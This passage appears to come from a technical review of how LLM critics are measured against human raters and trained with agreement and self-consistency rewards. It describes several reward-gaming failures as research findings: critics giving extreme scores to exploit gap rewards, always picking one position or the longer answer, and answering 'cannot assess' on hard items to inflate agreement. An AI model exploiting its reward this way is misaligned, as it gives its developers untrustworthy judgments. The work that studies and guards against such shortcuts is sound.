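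Averaging human scores can also make a critic look better. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the human score a critic is compared with may come from one rater or from the average of several. Suppose nine people's scores correlate with each other at 0.5, and a critic is exactly as noisy as each of them. The critic should correlate with any one person at 0.5, but with the average of all nine at √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67. Someone who compared 0.67 with 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the critic is better than a person, when the correlation is higher only because the average is less noisy than one person's scores. A fairer test would set one person aside and compare both that person and the critic with the average of the other eight.

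Averaging helps less when raters make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten critics, so the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent critics.

### Ties, refusals and pooled figures

In June 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch published a survey of how 24 papers on LLM judges report agreement. The choice of statistic mostly depended on the type of rating. The 11 papers on graded scores, the largest group, tended to report correlations, while those on pass-or-fail or pairwise verdicts used accuracy, percent agreement, win rates or kappa. The papers were much less consistent in how they handled ties, refusals, invalid outputs and cases where the critic said it could not assess an item. Some dropped these cases and others converted them into ordinary verdicts, but they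 almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

The choice can change the result a lot. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example, a human and a critic each judge whether 100 answers meet a criterion. Each says "met" 45 times, "not met" 35 times and "cannot assess" 20 times, though not always about the same answers. There are three common ways to score this:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Agreement | Kappa |
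|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either rater said it | 70 | 71.4% | 0.416 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third category | 100 | 60.0% | 0.370 |

Dropping the "cannot assess" items shows how well the critic does when both raters commit to a verdict. But a critic could improve this score by answering "cannot assess" on every hard item, so the score needs to be reported with the share of items it covers, here 70%. Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" keeps all the items but treats a critic that lacks information the same as one that found a fault. The third option keeps that distinction but requires deciding whether confusing "met" with "cannot assess" should be penalized as heavily as confusing it with "not met".

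Ties also make agreement figures hard to compare. Yagubyan quotes 81% agreement between humans on MT-Bench, the set of paired chatbot conversations. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found 66% among three experts who could also call a tie. The samples differ, but the treatment of ties probably explains much of the gap.

Pooling different kinds of items can hide weak agreement too. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested critics on whether two database entries refer to the same thing. Overall, the critics' scores had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the human scores, but among pairs that really did match, the correlations were only 0.228 to 0.412. The high overall correlations therefore came mostly from telling matches from non-matches, which is the easy part. The correlations for matching pairs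 were low partly because humans gave those pairs 9.8 on average, which left little variation to predict. *Beyond correlation* (2024) argues more generally that one overall correlation can obscure important discrepancies, and analyses items separately according to how much the human raters disagreed. Pooling can also hide how well critics and humans agree within a single prompt, which is often what matters in training.

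### The human baseline

A critic that matches one person's labels 70% of the time could be poor or excellent, depending on how often people match each other. Researchers therefore compare critic-human agreement with human-human agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the kappa between people was 0.76, so the critic's 0.71 looks good. Without the human baseline, it would be hard to tell whether the critic fell 0.29 short of perfect agreement because of its own errors or because the rules were ambiguous.

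Agreement with human raters is often reported as an average, which can hide differences between raters. *AlphaDiana*'s critic agreed with the two human annotators 88.0% of the time on average, slightly more than the 86.8% agreement between the humans. But it agreed with one annotator 91.5% of the time and with the other only 84.5%, so whether it did better than a person depends on which annotator's labels are used as the reference.

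Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal procedure, the alternative annotator test, which gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a critic can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, measure how well this annotator and the critic each match the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the critic does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the critic. Ties count towards both.
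4. Test whether the critic's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The critic passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three mathematicians score the odd-numbers proof 0, 0 and 0.5, and the critic scores it 0. When we set aside the mathematician who gave 0.5, the critic matches both of the others and that mathematician matches neither, so the critic wins this item. When we set aside one of those who gave 0, the critic and that mathematician each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

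This solves two problems with ordinary agreement figures. It measures the critic and the human against the same target, and it keeps the annotators' disagreements in the data instead of replacing them with a majority vote. But a critic can pass without being as good as a person, because the test makes an allowance for critics being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, a critic could pass if it did at least as well as an expert on 75% of items while the expert did at least as well as the critic on 85%.

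The test covered ten datasets and six models from 2024 and earlier. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of summaries that experts had rated. On SummEval, a small model called Mistral-v3 had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores, the lowest of the six, but it matched or beat a human annotator more often than the other five did. On one of the four qualities in the dataset, the experts had given 89% of summaries a 5. Mistral also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time.

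The scores here are lopsided, as in our earlier set. Mistral's scores were close to the experts', which Calderon and colleagues see as genuine alignment that correlation misses. But a critic can be close to the experts by nearly always giving a 5, which is useless for finding the bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight.

The test also needs each annotator to label enough items. The human study in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate only ten pairs each, so the tests against individual annotators had too little data to be informative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing the whole panel at once. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one at random with the critic's, and measures how much alpha changes, repeating this many times on resampled items. The critic passes if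 the test can rule out, at the 5% level, that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rose by 10% or more. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, for example, the test must rule out an alpha of 0.56 or lower for the mixed panel.

Critics passed in 71 of 201 combinations of critic and dataset, or in 95 when each critic used its best prompt. The result depended heavily on the task. Every critic passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none did on persuasiveness. One image dataset had independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against accuracy. Nine combinations of critic and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

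If the annotators barely agree with each other, a bad critic can easily pass either test. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a critic answering at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the critic shares with the annotators, and it can miss disagreement with a minority of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four critics passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in every demographic group.

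### Matching people without erring like them

An agreement figure shows how often raters disagree, but not on which items. Suppose two mathematicians each misjudge ten proofs in 100 because they are tired, while a critic misjudges ten because it never notices when a proof uses the same k for two different numbers. The critic could match the human baseline exactly, but a second mathematician would catch most of the first one's errors, while a second run of the critic would catch none of the first run's.

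In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers and two LLM critics judged the same model answers to riddles about the speakers' own cultures. Kappa for correctness was 0.80 between the humans and 0.79 to 0.81 between critics and humans, so by the usual standard each critic was as good as another native speaker. But the critics' errors had a pattern. Each rejected 25% to 29% of the valid answers that differed from the official one, compared with about 5% of answers that the humans had simply marked correct. They were also lenient towards the strongest models, and both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that humans had rejected. The two critics shared about two-thirds of their errors. Ranking models with these critics would give Gemini too much credit and penalise models that gave valid but unusual local answers, and kappa would not show either bias.

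*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM critics with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for the permitted answers, with no written reasoning. Six of the datasets had several human raters and graded scores. On four of the six, the critics' average weighted kappa with the human labels was higher than the human raters' baseline. But on every graded dataset, the critics agreed with each other more than with the labels. On one set of dialogues, their average weighted kappa was 0.61 with each other and 0.35 with the labels, compared with a human baseline of 0.29.

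The critics also tended to make the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM critics gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these answers may not be mistakes, since the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that had several ratings. Either way, asking one of these critics to check another would rarely change the verdict.

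## How are critics trained to agree with human labels?

Agreement rewards differ in how they compare a critic's rating with the gold label. When people disagree about an item, the method of comparison determines which rating the critic learns to give.

### Rewards for preferences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a critic that sees an image, a question and two answers, then names the better answer or calls a tie. They had about 40,000 of these comparisons, with preference labels from people or GPT models. Their reward was:

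$$r = 0.9 \, r_{\text{preference}} + 0.1 \, r_{\text{format}}$$

The preference term is 1 if the verdict exactly matches the label and 0 otherwise. The format term is 1 if the critic puts its reasoning and verdict inside the required markers.

Most agreement rewards include a format term, because the software has to find the verdict before it can check it. This term can make a big difference. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) subtracted 0.5 for a badly formatted judgment. Without that penalty, its 32-billion-parameter critic scored 79.4% instead of 90.5% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, RL cut the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%, which accounted for most of the improvement from RL. Measured agreement can therefore rise because of better formatting as well as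 better judgment.

An exact match on preferences ignores how much better one answer is. The JudgeLRM critics score both answers from 1 to 10, so Chen and colleagues could add up several rewards:

- **Format:** 1 for correct formatting, −0.5 for scores outside the scale, and −1 for severe errors.
- **Relation:** 2 if the scores put the answers in the same order as the gold scores, and −1.5 if they don't.
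- **Absolute:** 1 if both scores are exactly right, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2.
- **Confidence:** 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as the gold gap.

Suppose the gold scores are 8 and 7. Leaving out the format reward, four possible judgments would earn:

| Critic's scores | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
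|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 and 7 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 8 and 8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The reward still depends mainly on getting the preference right. The judgment "10 and 1" is off by eight points in total and "8 and 8" by only one, yet "10 and 1" earns far more. The confidence term also encourages exaggerating the gap between scores. If the gold scores are 8 and 4, a critic that answers 8 and 3 earns 0.2 more than one that answers 8 and 5. Still, the absolute and confidence rewards seem to help, since the larger critic's agreement with human labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8% without them.

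Rewarding a critic for the size of the gap between its two scores is risky when the labels show only which answer is better. An earlier version of Huang's paper, *Think-J* (2025), describes basing part of the reward on this gap. The critic learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100, and accuracy on RewardBench fell from 85.3% to 82.0% for one model and from 84.1% to 81.3% for another. This could happen if the critic gains reward equal to the gap when it is right and loses the same amount when it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, its expected reward is (2p − 1) times the gap, so it does best by making the gap as large as possible whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

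Huang and colleagues instead had the critic rate the strength of its preference from 1 to 3 and compared that rating with a gold strength. This raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.5% for the 32-billion-parameter critic but lowered it from 85.3% to 84.5% for the 7-billion-parameter critic.

### Rewards for scores

When the gold label is a score, exact match throws away even more information. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, point out, it treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the right score is 5. Other rewards give partial credit. Here ŝ is the critic's score, s is the gold score, and the scale runs from l to u. The examples use a scale from 1 to 5 and a gold score of 5:

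| Reward | Formula | Critic says 4 | Critic says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if ŝ = s, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaled absolute error | −\|ŝ − s\| / (u − l) | −0.25 | −1 |
| Scaled squared error | 1 − (ŝ − s)² / (u − l)² | 0.94 | 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | exp(−(ŝ − s)² / 2σ²) | 0.61 | 0.0003 |

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* uses scaled squared error, with −1 for an invalid score. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gaussian kernel for a critic that rates scientific papers, with the mean of the human reviewers' scores as the gold label. The width σ sets how quickly credit falls as the critic's score moves away from the gold score. A very narrow kernel gives credit almost only for exact matches, while a very wide one behaves like squared error.

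Dividing by the range of the scale only matters when the reward is added to another one. GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. But if an unreadable score gets a reward of −1, for example, the scaling determines how bad a wrong score is compared with an unreadable one.

### The reward decides what the critic reports

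Suppose five people rate an answer 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and each training example uses the rating of one of them, picked at random. The critic can't know which person's rating it will face, so the best it can do is give the score with the highest average reward:

| Critic's score | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 3.6 | 0% | 1.28 | **2.24** |
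| 4 | 20% | **1.2** | 2.4 |
| 5 | **40%** | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Exact match favours 5, the most common rating (the mode). Absolute error favours 4, the middle rating (the median). Squared error favours 3.6, the mean, or 4 if the critic can give only whole numbers. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) similarly argues that asking forecasters for a "best" prediction is meaningless unless they know how they will be scored, because the mean of what they expect is best under squared error and the median is best under absolute error.

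The same reasoning applies to groups of items that a critic cannot tell apart. Most datasets have only one label per item, but the items in such a group can have different labels. If developers average the human ratings before training, as Zeng and colleagues did, they have already chosen the mean as the target, whichever reward they use afterwards.

The choice matters most when people are divided. Suppose three people give an answer a 1 because they find it offensive, and two give it a 5 because they find it funny. Exact match and absolute error both teach the critic to say 1, which is the mode and the median. Squared error teaches it to say the mean, which is 2.6, or 3 in whole numbers. If one of the three critical raters switches to a 5, the mode and median jump to 5, while the mean rises only to 3.4. So exact match and absolute error teach the critic to give the majority's score, however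 narrow the majority, and squared error teaches it a compromise that may match nobody's opinion. Similarly, a critic trained on exact match to predict preferences should give the same verdict whether 55% or 95% of people prefer the first answer.

These rewards also discourage the critic from reproducing the spread of human opinion. Suppose that over many runs on the first example it gives 1, 3 and 4 in 20% of runs each, and 5 in the other 40%. This matches the distribution of the raters' scores, but it agrees with a randomly chosen rater only 28% of the time, while a critic that always gives 5 agrees 40% of the time. Agreement training can therefore make a critic more stable even without a stability reward, but the stable rating doesn't show that three of the five raters gave a lower one.

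Similarly, across a whole dataset, a critic that has trouble telling good items from bad ones can earn a decent reward by giving everything a typical score. Most papers in Zeng and colleagues' data had ratings between 5 and 6, so the researchers used fewer of those and more with extreme ratings to keep the critic from giving every paper a middle score.

### Why kappa makes an awkward reward

Researchers often judge critics by weighted kappa, which is calculated over a set of items and is undefined for a single rating. Using kappa as the reward therefore gives every item in a training batch the same credit.

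Suppose four essays have human scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the critic gives them 1, 2, 3 and 1. The quadratic weighted kappa for the batch is 0.10, so the three correct ratings get the same low reward as the wrong one. If the batch contained only the first three essays, kappa would be 1. The reward for a rating therefore depends heavily on which other essays are in the batch.

Do, Ryu and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards*, tried to get around this. Their critics scored essays on several traits, such as content, organization and word choice. As well as the usual kappa across the batch, they calculated a kappa across the traits of each essay, which differs from essay to essay, and averaged the two:

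$$r_{\kappa} = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \kappa_{\text{batch}} + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \kappa_{\text{traits}}$$

The trait kappa doesn't always reflect how far a critic's scores are from a human's. If a human gives an essay a 4 on every trait, a critic that gives it all 3s and a critic that gives it all 1s both get a kappa of 0. Do and colleagues added a reward based on squared error, which distinguishes these cases, and let the training process adjust the weights of the two rewards. The weight on squared error grew as training went on.

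The gains from RL were small. On ASAP, a collection of about 13,000 student essays, average kappa rose from 0.695 to 0.699 for the smaller of two models and from 0.702 to 0.705 for the larger. Results varied by more than that between splits of the data, though a paired test found the improvements statistically significant. For the smaller model, the squared-error reward alone gave 0.696, while the kappa reward alone gave 0.691, which is worse than not using RL.

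That work is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and wrote only scores, with no reasoning. More recent methods reward each rating separately. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same essays using GRPO, with a reward based on scaled absolute error. Its kappa for the overall score averaged 0.802, compared with 0.784 for a version fine-tuned to output only scores and 0.805 for a single human rater. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger general model, reached only 0.446 with an ordinary prompt, partly because it scored the essays too low. Agreement training may therefore owe much of its effect to teaching the local grading standard, which even a very capable model can't infer from an ordinary prompt.

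Rewarding the critic only for its scores improved those scores but made its written feedback worse. On a checklist of 166 yes-or-no items, graded by GPT-5.5, feedback quality fell from 0.698 before training to 0.561 after. Jin and colleagues suggest that the critic stopped needing the feedback once it could predict scores directly from the essay. Training it to output no feedback at all lowered kappa by less than 0.001. Adding a reward for good feedback raised the feedback score to 0.840 without reducing agreement, so the two goals don't seem to conflict.

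Correlation has the same drawback as kappa: it is computed over a set of items. Zhang and colleagues prove that squared error is a good substitute, because the prediction that minimizes it also gives the highest possible Pearson correlation. That prediction is the expected gold score given what the critic has read and written, so their method has the critic report a probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as TrustJudge does. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the correlation with gold scores was 0.084 higher on average than after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.183 higher than before any training. Training with exact match instead, from the same fine-tuned starting point, hurt correlation.

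### What agreement training achieves

Proponents of agreement rewards argue that the method requires little and brings large gains. A simple program can check a verdict against a label, so developers can apply the RL methods that worked well for mathematics and coding. They also don't need examples of good reasoning. Wang and colleagues had a GPT-written rationale for every comparison but discarded them all because they worried that a critic trained on them would just repeat GPT's criteria. They wanted the critic to learn its own way to compare answers. On two tests of visual critics, its average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 68.1%. It also scored 5.7% higher than its starting model across 26 visual benchmarks, most of which test answering questions rather than judging answers.

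The most important claim is that agreement improves on items the critic has never seen. Chen and colleagues tested this by training the same models with RL and with supervised fine-tuning, using GPT-4's labels from the JudgeLM dataset both times. Agreement with the gold labels was:

| Model size and test set | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RL (JudgeLRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, GPT-4 labels (JudgeLM) | 72.3% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
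| 7 billion, GPT-4 labels (JudgeLM) | 76.9% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| 3 billion, human labels (PandaLM) | 68.5% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| 7 billion, human labels (PandaLM) | 64.0% | 73.6% | 78.3% |

RL was hardly better than fine-tuning on GPT-4's labels, but on human labels it was better by 7.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the critics more about GPT-4's habits, while RL taught them something that carried over better to new questions and raters. An older fine-tuned critic with 33 billion parameters fits this pattern. It agreed with GPT-4 on 89.0% of items, more than either JudgeLRM critic did, but with people on only 75.2%.

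Some of the RL critic's advantage may come from reasoning before it scores, rather than from RL itself. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the RL critic reasons first, while the fine-tuned critic gives its scores and then explains them. The results across topics are consistent with this explanation. The larger RL critic beat fine-tuning by about 4 F1 points in the two categories with the most items that need reasoning to judge, and had no advantage in the category with the fewest. But there were only five categories, and a model decided which items needed reasoning.

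Huang and colleagues compared more training methods, using the same starting models and about 9,800 comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on RewardBench was 77.4% before training, 83.5% after fine-tuning on verdicts alone, 79.8% after fine-tuning on verdicts and correct reasoning, and 85.3% with their method, Think-J. A classifier that outputs only a number reached 77.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier nearly matched Think-J, at 83.9% to 84.1%. They also tried two versions of RL and reported whichever did better, which slightly favours their method.

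In Think-J, the critic could learn without example rationales, but a few hundred good ones helped. Before RL, Think-J fine-tuned the critic on 707 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. RL raised the Llama model from 68.8% to 80.8% without this step, and the model reached 84.1% with it. Reasoning also seemed to protect the critic from bad labels. After training on the lowest-quality part of a preference dataset, the classifier did worse than random guessing, while Think-J's accuracy held up fairly well.

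### Learning scores from preferences

Preference labels are much easier to collect than scores, but many uses of a critic require a score for a single answer. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses preference labels to train a critic that gives such scores. The critic first reads only the question and writes several sets of criteria. For each set, it then scores the preferred answer twice and the rejected answer twice, without seeing them side by side. The reward for each score of the preferred answer is the fraction of the rejected answer's scores that it exceeds, and the reward for each score of the rejected answer is the fraction of the preferred answer's scores that it falls below. A badly formatted judgment gets no reward.

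Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 7 and 8, and the rejected one gets 6 and 7.5. The 8 is higher than both rejected scores, so its reward is 1. The 7 is higher than only the 6, so its reward is 0.5. Similarly, the 6 gets 1 because it is lower than both preferred scores, and the 7.5 gets 0.5 because it is lower than only the 8. Three of the four comparisons are correct, so the criteria get 0.75. This scheme rewards the critic for choosing criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, as well as for applying them properly.

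The resulting critic has only 4 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues used about 5,700 comparisons for the RL stage. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 76.5% after fine-tuning on a stronger model's judgments, and then to 81.1% after RL. Its scores also became more consistent, with the variance across four scorings of the same answer using the same criteria falling from 0.62 before training to 0.18 after. Some developers add a separate reward for consistency, but here the win rate already discourages noise, because noisy scores are more likely to rank a pair of answers in the wrong order.

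However, the reward depends only on the order of the scores for answers to the same question, so, like correlation, it doesn't penalize a critic that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a small number of reliable human scores to anchor the scale.

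## How are critics trained to be stable, and does it make them more accurate?

Training a critic to agree with human labels can also make its ratings more stable, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Some developers reward stability directly, usually because they have few or no labels.

### Rewarding the majority verdict

The simplest stability reward is a vote. It comes from work on policies rather than critics. *TTRL* (2025) describes training a model on unlabelled questions by sampling many answers to each one, treating the most common answer as correct, and rewarding every answer that matches it. To train a critic this way, one votes on verdicts instead. If ŷ is the most common of the critic's K verdicts on an item, the reward for verdict y_j is:

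$$r_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_j = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Researchers call a label inferred like this a pseudo-label.

Suppose a critic grades our odd-numbers proof eight times and passes it five times. The majority verdict, "pass", becomes the pseudo-label, although the proof is wrong. Each of the five passes gets a reward of 1 and each of the three fails gets 0, so GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +0.77 and each fail −1.29. The update makes the critic more likely to pass the proof, so the wrong majority is larger next time. Once all eight verdicts are passes, the advantages are zero and the mistake stays unless training on other items undoes it.

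The same process helps when the majority is right. In general, it sharpens whatever the critic already leans towards. Here are two critics, each with 100 items:

| | Items it gets right 60% of the time | Items it gets right 40% of the time | Accuracy before | Accuracy after full sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 70 | 30 | 54% | 70% |
| Critic 2 | 30 | 70 | 46% | 30% |

Both critics end up perfectly stable and earn the full reward, so a developer without labels couldn't tell which one had got worse.

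Critic 1's improvement doesn't require any new knowledge. A majority vote over many runs of the untrained critic would also have scored 70%, and training only made a single run give the majority answer. In the T + B + E model, training removed the noise and kept the persistent error. To do better than the vote, the critic would have to learn something from the items it mostly gets right that also helps on the ones it mostly gets wrong.

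Sharpening is also noisier than the table suggests, because each round samples only eight verdicts per item. If the critic gets an item right 60% of the time, the majority verdict is right in 59% of rounds and wrong in 17%, and the vote is tied in 23%. A few wrong majorities early in training could push the critic toward the wrong verdict on that item.

Research on policies describes the harmful case. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a popular wrong answer can earn rewards and so gain votes each round, and proposes checking answers with tools to prevent this. According to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. Its method tracks how dominant each question's leading answer is and how often that answer has changed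 recently. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards all the information in the minority answers, even though the majority may reflect a systematic bias.

The risk is probably greater for critics than for policies that solve mathematics problems. Wrong answers to a hard problem tend to differ from one another, so a correct answer can win with few votes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers answer the same questions. On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the four never all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, they all gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time. When a critic chooses between two answers, only one verdict can be wrong, so every mistaken vote goes to that verdict.

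### The constant verdict and how to prevent it

A critic rewarded for matching its own verdicts can earn the full reward without being accurate. With 100 pairs of answers and two possible verdicts on each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of verdicts. A critic that consistently repeats any one set earns the full reward, but only one set is entirely correct. For example, the critic could always prefer the first answer or, if it scores proofs, give every proof a 1.

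GRPO can push a critic towards giving the same verdict on every item, but only indirectly, through habits that affect many items at once. Training on a single item doesn't do this, because it stops once the critic's verdicts on that item agree, whatever they are. But if a critic leans slightly towards the first answer, that answer will win the vote on many of the pairs the critic finds hard, and training on each of those pairs strengthens the habit.

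One safeguard is to pool verdicts from both orders. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this while training one model to write answers and judge them. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and compares each of the six pairs four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. The software ranks the answers by how often they win. Each verdict earns the judge +1 if its chosen answer ranks above the other, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie. The reward therefore measures agreement with a ranking built from the judge's own verdicts.

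A judge that always picks the first answer gains nothing here, because each answer in a pair wins twice and any +1 comes with a −1. Without the swap, the same judge would have the first answer beat three opponents, the second two, the third one and the fourth none. That ranking is perfectly consistent, so every verdict would earn +1. When Ou and colleagues removed the swap, the judge did develop a position bias, though towards the second answer.

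Swapping the order doesn't stop a judge from following some other fixed rule, such as preferring the longer answer. Ou and colleagues therefore counted a win towards the ranking only if the two answers' lengths were within about 20% of each other, and gave shorter winners more credit. Without these controls, the average length of the model's summaries passed 1,000 tokens (word fragments) within a few rounds, instead of staying around 600. But developers can only block a shortcut they know about, and neither check would catch a bias towards confident wording, for example.

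Rewarding the judge seemed to help the model write better answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares answers to general questions, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90% with the full method, but only to 54.50% without the judge's reward. These figures measure answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence that the model's verdicts became more accurate.

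Starting from a critic that is already right on most items also helps. So does penalizing drift from the starting model, though SERL omits that penalty. Developers can forbid ties and test the trained critic on minimal edits that should change its verdict.

### ConsistRM: a vote with a memory

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, tried to make the vote harder to corrupt. Their critics, trained at the Chinese company Baidu, read a question and two answers, write a critique and name the better answer. Each time a pair comes up in training:

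1. The critic judges it eight times. A verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second, and the software averages the eight.
2. The software also averages the pseudo-labels that the pair received on earlier visits.
3. It adds the two averages, and the sign of the sum becomes the new pseudo-label. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward this time.
4. A verdict that matches the pseudo-label earns 1, and one that doesn't earns −1. A badly formatted judgment gets −5.
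5. The software converts the critiques into vectors and ranks them by how closely they resemble each other. The most typical ones earn a bonus of 0.1, provided that their verdicts match the pseudo-label.

As a formula, the pseudo-label on visit n is:

$$\hat{y}^{(n)} = \operatorname{sign}\left( \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat{y}^{(i)} \right)$$

The memory strongly influences the label. Suppose a pair's only earlier pseudo-label favours the first answer, so the memory average is −1. If the critic now prefers the second answer by five verdicts to three, the current average is +0.25, the sum is −0.75, and the label still favours the first answer. Even a unanimous vote for the second answer would only bring the sum to zero, and reversing the label would then take a vote of at least seven to one on the next visit. The critic can therefore drift without changing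 the label, but a label that starts out wrong is equally hard to correct, and training visits each pair only four times.

Liang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80.25% at the start of training to 91.50% after 320 steps. When they removed the pairs with wrong pseudo-labels and trained again, the critic's average score only changed from 73.5 to 73.3, so the wrong labels seem to have done little harm.

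The bonus for typical critiques is small compared with the reward for the verdict, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose all eight verdicts match the pseudo-label and four of the critiques get the bonus, so the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the verdicts had been right and half wrong. When the critic gives the same verdict every time on a pair, training therefore only pushes its critiques to be more alike.

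These are the average scores on five tests of choosing the better answer, for critics based on two sizes of Qwen3:

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 68.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human labels | 70.7 | 67.8 |
| RL on human labels | 72.5 | 69.8 |
| RL on the majority verdict | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2 | 70.3 |
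| ConsistRM | 73.5 | 71.0 |

Plain majority voting gave about half the benefit of human labels for the larger critic and three quarters for the smaller one. ConsistRM did better than human labels for both. The memory seems essential, because without it the larger critic's average fell to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model. That version still had the critique bonus but did worse than plain majority voting, so the bonus may help only when the pseudo-labels are good. The table gives no error bars, and some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

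ConsistRM is not quite label-free either, because Liang and colleagues used human labels before training to remove pairs that the critic got right all eight times. This may not matter much, since a developer without labels could have removed every pair on which all eight verdicts agreed, and the critic learns little from those pairs about which answer to choose.

Surprisingly, training a critic on its own votes, as ConsistRM does, improved it more than training it on human labels. For the smaller critic, this is mostly because of how JudgeBench is scored. JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the critic is right in both orders, so it rewards stability as well as accuracy. ConsistRM scored 56.1 on it, and label training scored 51.1. On the other four tests, the differences were between −0.2 and +0.4. The larger critic's advantage over label training was more evenly spread, with gains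 of 1.5 points on JudgeBench and 2.3 on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

Liang and colleagues also scored the smaller critics on RewardBench in both ways, which lets us estimate what happened to the order flips. If the ordinary score is the average over the two orders, it equals the share of pairs the critic gets right in both orders plus half the share that flip. For label training, the ordinary score was 80.0 and the both-orders score 71.4, so about 17.2% of pairs flipped. The same calculation for all three critics gives:

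| Training (4 billion parameters) | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| RL on human labels | 71.4% | 17.2% | 11.4% |
| ConsistRM | 74.2% | 12.2% | 13.6% |

ConsistRM had 5 points fewer flips than label training. Pairs that it got right in both orders rose by 2.8 points and pairs that it got wrong in both rose by 2.2, which is close to the even split expected from settling each flip at random. The comparison with the untrained critic is more favourable, since flips fell by 5.6 points and 4.5 of those points went to pairs that ConsistRM got right in both orders.

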